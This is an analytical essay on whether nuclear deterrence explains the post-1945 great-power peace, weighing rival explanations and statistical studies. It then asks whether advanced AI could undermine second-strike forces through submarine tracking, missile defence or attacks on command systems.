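The record lets us put an upper limit on the annual risk of nuclear war, but we can't tell from it what kept the risk down. People who cite the long peace usually have in mind the nuclear revolution thesis, that mutual vulnerability to nuclear retaliation makes major war between nuclear powers irrational and so transforms world politics. Knowing why deterrence held would be more useful than counting years of peace, because we could then check whether the same reasons would apply to states with advanced AI.

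### From exposed cities to cautious leaders

For most of history, a state had to beat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's people. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes the power to take things by force from the power to hurt. In both world wars, states mostly had to win before they could use the power to hurt, because armies shielded the land behind them and ordinary bombs could not decide the war in Europe on their own. A victorious army could always slaughter a defenceless population, so Schelling did not think nuclear weapons were new in how many people they could kill. He thought they were new because a state could now do this without winning first, and even while losing, so victory no longer protected the winner.

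Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, an essay from the collection *The Absolute Weapon*, had already worked out most of what follows from this. He expected that even a defence that shot down nine attacking planes in ten would not save the cities. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. Otherwise, he argued, the aggressor would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory would be worth that. An aggressor would be deterred even if it only believed there was a good chance of retaliation. He concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them.

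Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the effect on leaders. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s on scant information, because they expected an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful over Cuba, since neither could win much and both might lose everything. Waltz also thought that a state with a nuclear deterrent had less need of extra territory as a buffer, which removed an old reason for war. (He gave nuclear weapons only half the credit for the peace, and the other half to a world with just two great powers.)

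Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the thesis its fullest form in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Gavin, collects essays on how the book had held up after thirty years. In it, Nina Tannenwald quotes Jervis's main predictions. If the theory was right, the superpowers would stay at peace and crises would be rare. Neither side would press its bargaining advantages to the limit, the status quo would be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes would have little to do with who had more weapons.

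In the thesis, "mutual vulnerability" means that each side's cities are vulnerable, not its weapons. If the weapons are vulnerable too, the result is crisis instability, a danger Waltz recognised.

### Threats that nobody would choose to carry out

The war in Ukraine showed that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the stakes are small and the other side can strike back.

As Avey (2023) explains in *Just Like Yesterday?*, Schelling's solution was that a state can raise the danger of a nuclear war starting by chance, rather than threaten to start one. It can do this by, for example, putting forces on alert or sending troops where they might clash. A crisis then becomes a competition in risk-taking, and the side willing to run more risk wins.

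Suppose a disputed city is worth 10 to the challenger and 30 to the defender, and either would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Even if the challenger is sure the defender will give in unless war comes first, it should stand firm only while the risk of war is below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. By the same reasoning, the defender can stand firm up to 30/1,030, or about 2.9 percent. The defender therefore wins by raising the risk to 2 percent, although neither side would ever deliberately choose war. An extra thousand warheads could change the outcome only if they changed how much the city is worth to either side or how much a war would destroy.

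If the challenger foresees all this, it never starts the crisis, and peace holds without either side risking war. But if the two sides can discover each other's limits only by testing them, each crisis carries some risk of war. If that risk is 2 percent per crisis, the chance of war over ten crises is about 18 percent.

Schelling applied the idea in a memo that Kennedy read in July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Gavin recounts that Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to show the Soviets how dangerous the situation had become, and should choose targets for the message they would send rather than for their military value. McGeorge Bundy noted that the memo had made a deep impression on Kennedy. Gavin objects that the Soviets might have mistaken such a strike for the start of a general war and fired everything they had.

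Avey sees a tension between the thesis, which is meant to explain why leaders are cautious, and the idea of a contest that rewards the bolder side. He thinks the fear of unintended escalation is a better foundation, because two nuclear forces on alert are already dangerous enough without anyone creating risks on purpose.

### The stability–instability paradox

If neither side would ever start a nuclear war, both might feel free to fight smaller ones. This is the stability–instability paradox, usually credited to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. He argued that two states will be less inhibited about conventional war, and even about limited nuclear use, if both know a disarming strike is impossible. President Eisenhower had heard a version of this argument by May 1958, when he told his National Security Council that someone had called mutual deterrence an umbrella for small wars, but he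 was sceptical of it.

Jervis answered that small wars are not safe either, because they can escalate even if nobody wants them to. Avey points out that this makes imperfect control part of what keeps the peace. If leaders had complete command of their forces, the paradox would apply in full. The near misses of 1962 show how easily a war could have started, but they may also have frightened leaders into ending the crisis. Kennedy complained, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," when he learned that a U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory.

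Brendan Green, a recent critic of the thesis, asks why a danger that depends on irrationality or lost control would not also wreck deterrence in peacetime. Avey replies that the danger is low while forces are at rest and rises as armies mobilise, and that leaders become more afraid at that point as they learn the details of their own war plans.

The Kargil war of 1999 is the hardest case for this reply. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, quotes an interview from the winter of 2000 in which Waltz said that India and Pakistan could no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir, although they had fought one the year before. Avey draws on Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, who found that the danger of unintended escalation at Kargil was low because the location was remote, India controlled its weapons tightly and both sides had clear red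 lines. India also held back from widening the war, partly because Pakistan's looser control of its weapons made an accident on the Pakistani side more likely. This explanation fits the facts, but it was offered after the war, and a single case is weak evidence for it.

### Six conditions

Taken together, these arguments depend on six conditions.

1. **Survivable retaliation.** Each side has a second-strike capability. Brodie called securing this the "first and most vital step" for American security. Schelling compared states without it to two gunfighters in a Western. Each can certainly kill the other, but only the slower one dies, so both have reason to draw early.

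2. **Known and lasting capabilities.** Each side can judge what the other's forces would do and expects that judgment to hold for years. Waltz contrasted missiles with battleships. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a better missile does not make the enemy's missiles useless, because missiles do not fight each other. He allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. Brodie's worst fear of this kind was a state that secretly built bombs after the others had agreed to give them up.

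3. **An identifiable attacker.** The victim knows whom to punish. Brodie found the opposite idea almost too preposterous to answer, since there were only two or three first-rank powers and no attack would come without obvious hostility beforehand. He was judging the world of 1946, in which a major attack meant fleets of bombers or rockets.

4. **Leaders who fear the loss.** The people who decide care about what retaliation would destroy. Brodie could not rule out reckless or desperate rulers, and hoped that their generals at least would see that aggression was no longer cheap. Schelling used the example of a driver who bluffs his way through a junction. The bluff works only if someone who values his own life is driving the other car, and it fails against an unmanned vehicle.

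5. **Time to decide.** Leaders can find out what is happening and think before they act. Schelling worried less about the number of people nuclear weapons could kill than about their speed, which could squeeze a world war into a few hours and hand decisions to "computerized programs".

6. **A status quo both can live with.** Each side prefers the present situation to a gamble on war, and believes that the other will leave it alone if it does nothing. Waltz expected the defender of its own territory to have the stronger will, and an attacker who knows this to hold back. But a threat only works if obeying it brings safety. Schelling noted that the prospect of certain death gives its target no choice.

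Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and they affect one another. Condition 5 depends heavily on condition 1, because a force that can survive an attack does not have to fire on warning. Other pairs conflict. Hiding submarines makes retaliation more secure but makes it harder for the enemy to know what it faces. Brodie wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be able to act alone if the capital was destroyed, which protects retaliation but takes the decision away from political leaders. To limit the danger, he required the commander to be certain first that atomic bombs were hitting the country.

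Nuclear deterrence did not always meet these conditions. Soviet forces were vulnerable for much of the 1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed bitterly over Berlin, yet neither attacked the other. Perhaps deterrence doesn't need all of the conditions, or perhaps something else, including luck, made up for the missing ones. Anyone who applies the thesis to AI has to decide which conditions are essential. Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive AI, for example, rests mainly on condition 1.

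### The challenge from Lieber and Press, and from Green

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press ask why nuclear states still behave much like earlier great powers. If the ability to retaliate makes a state safe, it should have little need for arms races, allies or strategic territory. According to Vieluf's (2021) summary in *Review*, they answer that scholars misunderstood nuclear stalemate, in which neither side can win. They argue that stalemate is hard to reach, can be reversed, and does not deter everything.

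Waltz thought mutual vulnerability was easy to reach. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as writing that even poor states could build small, survivable forces and that "A minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one". Lieber and Press think it is much harder, because a safe arsenal must be able to survive any conceivable disarming strike, and they date mutual assured destruction only from 1965. They argue that a smaller arsenal discourages attack in peacetime but becomes a prime target once a war has begun. They call the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s a "double-edged sword", because it made an American attack less likely but would have made one far more destructive.

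Lieber and Press argue that nuclear stalemate can be lost again. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building more, and Lieber and Press think better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are making hardening and hiding less effective. Even where stalemate holds, a state that fears losing a conventional war may plan to use a few nuclear weapons early to force the other side to stop fighting. That plan requires a larger and more varied arsenal than retaliation alone would.

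According to Avey, Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) uses declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American leaders kept seeking an advantage in the 1970s, when the stalemate was supposedly at its firmest. They used arms control talks to limit the number of weapons, where the Soviets were strong, while leaving themselves free to improve quality, where the United States was ahead. Green thinks this was reasonable, because the nuclear balance was more delicate than the thesis allows and an advantage could reassure allies or divert Soviet resources. Tannenwald adds that the United States kept trying to escape vulnerability. President Reagan pursued missile defence, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had come closest to writing mutual vulnerability into law.

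Gavin argues that nuclear weapons caused some of the crises that deterrence is credited with containing. West Berlin was 100 miles inside hostile territory, where no conventional army could have held it. He doubts that the United States would have guaranteed the city without nuclear weapons, and without that guarantee there would have been no Berlin crisis. Even if deterrence kept every such crisis from becoming a war, it may have done less for peace overall than that record suggests.

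### The defenders' replies

Craig and Amadae (2021), reviewing Lieber and Press's *The myth of the nuclear revolution* under the same title, argue that Lieber and Press attack the wrong claim. The important claim, they say, is that nuclear powers will not wage major war on each other. Egypt, Argentina and Mao's China all fought nuclear powers, but none of them had nuclear weapons at the time. Lieber and Press accept that nuclear powers have not fought a major war with each other. Great powers had repeatedly tried to conquer one another for centuries, and Craig and Amadae think that ending this would be enough to count as a revolution.

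They also deny that decades of arms racing show it was rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and regarded South Vietnam as a core interest for about twenty, then abandoned both policies. Military planners may have prepared to win a nuclear war, but when one seemed close, over Berlin and Cuba, presidents made large concessions to avoid it despite a huge American lead in weapons. Craig and Amadae add that the American turn towards war-winning plans in the 1970s was a political choice, not a response to new Soviet weapons. Jervis similarly argued that officials went on applying pre-nuclear ideas that nuclear weapons had made useless.

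This defence creates a problem for the thesis, which relies on governments seeing the folly of war. If they can misjudge their strategic position for thirty years, we cannot simply assume that they will see it. Craig and Amadae's distinction between planners and presidents helps, because it suggests that fear makes the few people who have to decide think more carefully. Condition 4 then depends on who those people are and whether the decision really reaches them.

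The historical dispute is also about whether a lead in nuclear weapons is useful if it is too small to allow a disarming strike. In *The False Promise of Superiority* (2023), James Lebovic argues that such a lead gives almost no leverage, which would make much of the arms competition a waste. Most of the reviewers in Shimko, Avey and colleagues (2025), *Roundtable Review 16-33*, found this persuasive. One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann, agreed that the Cuban crisis broadly supports Lebovic's argument but doubted that Lebovic's chapter on the crisis proved it.

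Avey notes that the critics rely heavily on the United States. British and French nuclear policy fits the thesis much better, and no other state has spent as much as the United States on protecting allies and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States is a large exception, since the long peace mostly concerns that country and the Soviet Union, whose forces came closest to matching the American ones in size and scope.

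### Deterring war and ending rivalry

Much of the quarrel goes away once we separate two claims, that fear of retaliation prevented major war and that it made rivalry pointless.

| Prediction of the thesis | Record |
|---|---|
| No major war between the superpowers | None happened |
| Few crises | Several from 1958 to 1962, and fewer direct confrontations afterwards |
| Outcomes do not follow the nuclear balance | Disputed |
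| Little reason for arms racing | Arms racing continued throughout |

The prediction in the last row clearly failed, which should lower our confidence in the one in the first row. Avey asks why we should trust the theory about peace when so many of its other predictions fail. In the four recent critical books he reviews, the critics all concede that nuclear weapons make major war less likely, but he finds that they do little to demonstrate it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, and explanations unrelated to nuclear weapons remain possible.

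The failure is less damaging than it looks, though, because a state can have good reason to arm without having any reason to attack. In the earlier payoff example, a first strike gains 10 if it disarms the enemy and loses 100 if it does not. Suppose new sensors raise the chance of success from 10 to 40 percent. The average payoff from attacking rises from −89 to −56, which is still much worse than the 0 from waiting. But if war seemed inevitable, the sensors would have cut the expected loss from striking first by more than a third. A cautious government might well buy them for that reason, and its rival would then buy more submarines.

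This kind of rivalry may even have helped keep the peace, if fear of falling behind led each side to keep its forces survivable. In that case, condition 1 held because governments spent heavily for decades to maintain it.

In a crisis, the same government might believe there is an even chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting would then be worth −50, only slightly better than attacking at −56. If the attack's chance of success rose by another ten percentage points, attacking would be worth −45 and become the better choice. An arms race can therefore remove nearly all of the advantage of waiting in a crisis, even while deterrence looks solid through years of calm.

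## Other explanations of the peace and attempts to test them

Nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as several other changes that could have kept the great powers from fighting. By the end of 1945, World War II had killed about 50 million people, the losers had no armies left, and the two strongest winners dominated Europe. If changes like these kept the peace, it would probably have held without nuclear threats, and we could learn little from its length about whether such threats work. The carry-over weight w would then be close to 0 for any claim that AI powers will deter one another, although they might still stay at peace for other reasons.

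### A peace without the bomb

The political scientist John Mueller made the best-known case against the nuclear explanation in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He accepted that nuclear war is terrifying, but thought that repeating the Second World War was terrifying enough to deter war. He compared the two to jumping from the 50th floor and from the 5th, and said that anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying would avoid both.

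The First World War was horrifying too, and it did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that most countries had learned from the First, and that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would probably never have started another world war. Germany, Japan and Italy started the Second because they wanted territory. After 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a third, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology also favoured subversion, local uprisings and civil wars over a direct attack on the West.

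Mueller emphasized the fear of escalation most. The leaders who began the two world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. Europe's generals expected a quick decision in 1914, and Germany and Japan at first won a series of easy victories in the Second World War. The Korean War made such optimism harder to sustain. Stalin at least tolerated North Korea's attack despite the American lead in atomic weapons, but the United States then fought hard for a country it had called peripheral, and the Soviets tried nothing similar again. The Americans lost much of their enthusiasm for "rolling back" communism after their advance into North Korea brought China into the war.

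Churchill believed that only the atomic bomb protected Western Europe from the Soviet army. Mueller thought American factories would have been enough, because even if the Soviet army had conquered Western Europe, the United States could still have mobilised and worn it down, as it had Japan. Stalin knew how much those factories could produce, because during the war they had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots while also supplying America's own war against Germany and Japan.

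Mueller's argument counts against the importance of nuclear weapons more than against deterrence. In his account, fear of an intolerable war still held both sides back, but a conventional war would have been intolerable too. However, leaders can easily talk themselves out of fearing a conventional war, as they did in 1914 and 1939. It is much harder to imagine a short, easy war against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Nuclear weapons may therefore have produced much of the belief in escalation that Mueller treats as a separate cause.

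He concluded that stability was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. If he was right, AI could remove one of them without ending the peace.

### Blocs, trade, democracy and norms

Waltz gave half the credit for the peace to there being only two great powers. With one serious rival to watch and no ally it had to keep, each superpower had fewer chances to miscalculate. Waltz thought the two would have been far stronger than any other country even without nuclear weapons, so this cause does not depend on them. But the great powers have still not fought each other in the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

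Trade and wealth also make war expensive. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that every nuclear power except North Korea has a great deal of wealth to lose, and that their economies now depend on one another. Norman Angell argued before the First World War that trade made conquest pointless, but Britain and Germany fought despite trading heavily with each other. Trade also does little to explain why the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War, because they bought so little from each other. The theory that democracies do not fight one another, which Michael Doyle and Bruce Russett did much to develop, can explain peace between France and West Germany, but not between the United States and the Soviet Union.

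The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro attribute the peace to a norm against conquest, which they trace to a 1928 treaty outlawing war. Before the treaty, a state could usually keep what it conquered. Afterwards, other governments increasingly refused to recognise such gains, which made conquest less rewarding. But the norm does not bind a determined great power, since Russia annexed parts of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

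Nina Tannenwald describes the nuclear taboo as a moral and political inhibition against using nuclear weapons first. Her best evidence is that the United States did not use them in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, although neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fear of Soviet retaliation might explain some of the restraint in Vietnam, but it explains the restraint in 1991 poorly. The taboo helps explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but not why great powers have avoided conventional war. If anything, a leader who trusted an enemy to respect the taboo would have less reason to fear attacking that enemy. Scouras notes that many people see the taboo as increasingly fragile.

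### What the statistics can show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing how often different pairs of countries went to war, counting each pair once per year. He found that war was more likely when only one of the two had nuclear weapons and much less likely when both did. His estimate implied a reduction of about 2.7 million times for pairs of nuclear states.

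The data cannot support the estimate that nuclear weapons make war 2.7 million times rarer. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports 62 wars in 454,814 pair-years without two nuclear states, and none in 805 pair-years with two. At the first rate, we would expect only 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90 percent. We should therefore expect to see no wars even if nuclear weapons have no effect. If the estimate were right, we would expect one war in about 20 billion pair-years.

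The problem is what statisticians call separation. When one group has no wars, the standard model fits best if that group's risk is exactly zero, so the estimated effect grows towards infinity. Software may still report a finite number with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, attributed the 2009 result to a computational error that had inflated the effect several million times.

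Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, redid the analysis with a method designed to handle separation. They also controlled for earlier conflict and tested the effect of counting Kargil as a war. They found that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states. Steward collects the estimates as ratios, where 1 would mean that nuclear weapons make no difference.

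| Analysis | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs relative to nuclear pairs | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | About 2.7 million | 893,000 to 8.5 million |
| Bell and Miller, without Kargil | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Bell and Miller, with Kargil | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

Bell and Miller's estimates have wide confidence intervals. With the Kargil War excluded, their results are consistent with nuclear weapons making war anywhere from 30 times less likely to 11 times more likely. They showed that the evidence for a huge effect was unsound, but their own result is too imprecise to be evidence that the effect is zero.

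Their method has its own problem because it uses the Jeffreys prior, which in the simplest case adds half an observation to each cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this gives nuclear pairs a war rate of 0.5/806, against 62.5/454,815 for other pairs. War then looks about 4.5 times as common between nuclear states, although the data contain no such war. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, similarly warns that this prior often influences the result too much. In Bell and Miller's fuller model without Kargil, the estimate still leans towards peace, but the reversal in the simple case shows how much depends on the analyst's assumptions.

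### Why nuclear pairs are hard to compare

Governments build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies, so the weapons are not randomly assigned and a simple comparison of states with and without them can mislead. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, report that the average level of conflict between 1954 and 2010 was 0.25 for pairs of nuclear states and 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons, on a scale where the worst case scored 7. Most of that gap exists because the comparison group includes thousands of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Comparing India and Pakistan with such pairs would make nuclear weapons look dangerous even if the weapons had prevented several wars.

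Other differences would make nuclear pairs look more peaceful even if the weapons had no effect. Nuclear states include close allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no recorded conflict. Controlling for past conflict helps, but a government may build a bomb because it expects worse conflict to come, and nobody can measure that expectation well. It may also build one when a rivalry is at its peak, in which case tensions would have eased afterwards even without the bomb.

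Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve this problem by building an artificial comparison for each of three nuclear pairs. They blended other pairs of countries to match the nuclear pair's level of conflict before both sides had nuclear weapons, then compared the levels of conflict afterwards. Conflict rose as the stability–instability paradox predicts in only one of the three cases. This is a better comparison than Botswana and Costa Rica, but three cases of mostly limited conflict cannot show what prevents a major war.

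Coercive demands are easier to study than deterrence, because we can usually see whether the target gave in. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They explain that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing disputed land and that using them would have serious consequences for the state making the threat. According to Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?*, their later work finds that nuclear weapons do help states deter, largely because defenders care more about what is at stake. This pattern fits the nuclear revolution thesis better than it fits Mueller's claim that nuclear weapons are irrelevant.

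Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, also find a role for nuclear weapons. They see no good evidence that having more warheads helps states win crises, but states with a secure second strike did win more often. They caution that there have been too few nuclear crises to support strong conclusions, and the states with the most secure arsenals have also tended to be the strongest in other ways.

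### Why peace alone cannot decide

Suppose, purely for illustration, that we begin with three equally likely explanations and ask how probable each makes 77 years without a great-power war.

| Explanation (illustration) | Chance of 77 peaceful years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons made war too dangerous | 90% | 33% | 53% |
| Non-nuclear causes made war unattractive | 75% | 33% | 44% |
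| Nothing changed, and the world was lucky | 5% | 33% | 3% |

The peace nearly rules out luck as an explanation, but it favours the nuclear explanation over the non-nuclear one by only 1.2 to 1. Another 77 years of peace would raise that ratio to 1.44 to 1. If luck is left out, 95 percent confidence in the nuclear explanation would require other evidence that is about 16 times as likely under that explanation as under the non-nuclear one.

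Such evidence would have to come from cases where the two explanations' predictions differ. If nuclear weapons matter, the risk of war between nuclear states should change as their arsenals become more or less secure. Explanations based on contentment or memory do not predict this. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, has built a dataset to test for this change without having to compare nuclear states with all other states. In his model, a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely.

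The kind of fighting could also help distinguish between the explanations. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a model in which the danger of nuclear escalation makes conflicts rarer but possibly more aggressive and decisive. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Fear of nuclear war could explain this by pushing rivals into proxy wars, but Mueller would also expect it, given the Soviet preference for guerrillas and uprisings. Timing gives Mueller's side some support, since the clearest fall in the use of force that Braumoeller finds came when the Cold War ended, long after both superpowers had become vulnerable.

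Leaders' own reasons for restraint should be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to establish. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear fear kept the 1999 war between India and Pakistan from escalating. But India's army chief at the time said that India had stayed on its side of the Line of Control mainly out of concern for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the question.

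The most useful test case would be a discontented, risk-taking great power, because contentment could not explain its restraint. Russia since 2022 comes close. It invaded Ukraine, but it and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly. President Biden said in March 2022 that such a fight would be "World War III", which could mean a nuclear war or a conventional world war. The case favours the nuclear explanation, but not decisively, because NATO's conventional strength also gives Russia good reason to hold back.

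### What AI does to each cause

Nobody has measured how AI affects these causes, so the entries below are judgements about its most likely effect.

| Possible cause of peace | Effect of advanced AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear retaliation | Disputed: leaves alone or weakens | It depends on whether AI can find hidden weapons or disable the systems that command them |
| Fear of a long conventional war | Weakens | A leader who expects AI to bring a quick victory may stop fearing attrition, as leaders did in 1914 |
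| Memory of the world wars | Leaves alone | It is fading because the people who fought are dying |
| Contentment with the status quo | Weakens | A state that expects a rival's AI to overtake it cannot count on keeping what it has |
| Two dominant powers | Strengthens | The cost of chips and electricity favours the United States and China |
| Wealth at risk | Strengthens | If AI makes countries richer, they have more to lose |
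| Trade | Weakens | Countries that can automate production at home need each other less, and rivals already restrict sales of chips |
| Democracy | Weakens | A government that needs fewer soldiers and workers has fewer people to persuade |
| Norm against conquest | Leaves alone | It protects territory, so it does not cover sabotage or economic domination |
| Nuclear taboo | Leaves alone | It covers nuclear weapons only, and AI weapons have no equivalent |

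AI probably weakens both of the causes of the peace that Mueller relied on most, contentment and the fear of a long war. He allowed in 1988 that nuclear weapons might still prevent a war in extreme circumstances, such as when a great power desperately feared that it was about to lose an arms race, but he thought this so unlikely that he called the benefit purely theoretical. A race for superintelligence could create that fear, and nuclear deterrence would then matter much more than Mueller thought it had during the Cold War.

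## Whether AI would leave nuclear deterrence intact

If a race for superintelligence makes a government desperate, fear of nuclear retaliation may be its main restraint, so it matters whether AI would weaken that fear. The long peace also better supports the claim that nuclear deterrence will survive AI than it supports the claims about AI arsenals or sabotage. But each past year of peace counts almost fully as evidence only while enough nuclear forces could survive a first strike to retaliate, which is the first condition of the nuclear revolution thesis.

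In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described three ways a state might lose its second strike. A rival could find and destroy all its nuclear weapons before they were launched, shoot down the missiles it fired in retaliation, or cut its leaders off from their forces. A rival can also combine these methods, since good missile defenses would mean it did not have to destroy every missile before launch.

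### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors and pick out patterns that people miss. But the attacker would need a huge number of sensors, some of them in waters the other side patrols, and the other side could jam them or feed them false signals. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could ruin the attack.

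This protection has been partly lost before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines quite well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviets were slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the case shows that a state can go years without realizing how exposed it is.

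Mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China drive between hiding places, are probably more vulnerable. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can read. AI is good at sorting through such data, so it could greatly shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. Lalwani points out that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads.

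The political scientist Paul Bracken thinks the balance has already shifted. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he writes that AI and other new technologies can now track mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers using a phone app to track how their customers drive. The comparison is weak because drivers choose to install the app to get a discount, while submarine crews would not agree to be tracked.

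An attacker also has to succeed against every target at about the same time. Suppose a state has 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 32 percent chance of destroying all 112. In the earlier payoff example, attacking made sense only with at least a 91 percent chance of success, which would require a chance of more than 99.9 percent against each target. If the defender added 100 launchers, the chance of destroying every target would fall from 32 percent to 12 percent.

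The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If a single breakthrough exposed every launcher, an attack on 200 of them might be almost as likely to succeed as an attack on 100. Adding launchers would then help little, and the defender would need a different kind of weapon that the breakthrough did not expose.

### Geist on sensor fusion

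Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible. His argument concerns sensor fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. Part of the difficulty is deciding which reports describe the same object. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to match the two lists, and adding a third sensor squares that number. Geist thinks the problem may be intractable even for a quantum computer, and that the defender can make it as hard as they like by adding decoys. Fearon draws on Geist's argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

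Computers often find good answers to problems whose worst cases are intractable, and most of the possible matches would be obviously wrong, so the number of combinations alone does not show that AI could not find the right one. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. The argument is stronger where information is missing. If no sensor detected a submarine, more computing power will not reveal where it is, though a superintelligence might design better sensors.

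Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective and so allows deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list such a machine among the superweapons that could undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because the methods that hide a state's missiles could also hide its preparations for an attack.

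### Missile defence

A national missile defense system has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

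In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike is cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. If that country's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with the interceptors would win.

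The numbers in Pimpale's example don't quite work, because an interceptor's cost would have to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. He forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. His data on two rocket companies suggest that even this would be hard. Production and launches account for between 31 and 51 percent of their spending, so if AI made everything else free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale replies that the savings could be larger, because production also includes a lot of office work and parts are expensive mainly because of research and testing. But the rival could respond with decoys. If a decoy costs $50,000 and the shield can't distinguish it from a warhead, even a $100,000 interceptor is too expensive.

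Fearon adds that a near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to deliver nuclear weapons by sea or smuggle them in beforehand. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

### Command systems and secret codes

An attacker might not have to find the weapons straight away if it could stop the order to fire them. But the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help block the order, and also the hardest to assess. The attacker would probably need hidden access to the network for a long time, and if the other side discovered the intrusion, it could look like the start of a war.

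Fearon argues that cutting communications would only work for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact. Some countries have also planned for losing contact altogether. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

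Fearon suggests protecting the messages themselves by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that the sender and receiver share in advance. Encryption usually depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring a very large number.

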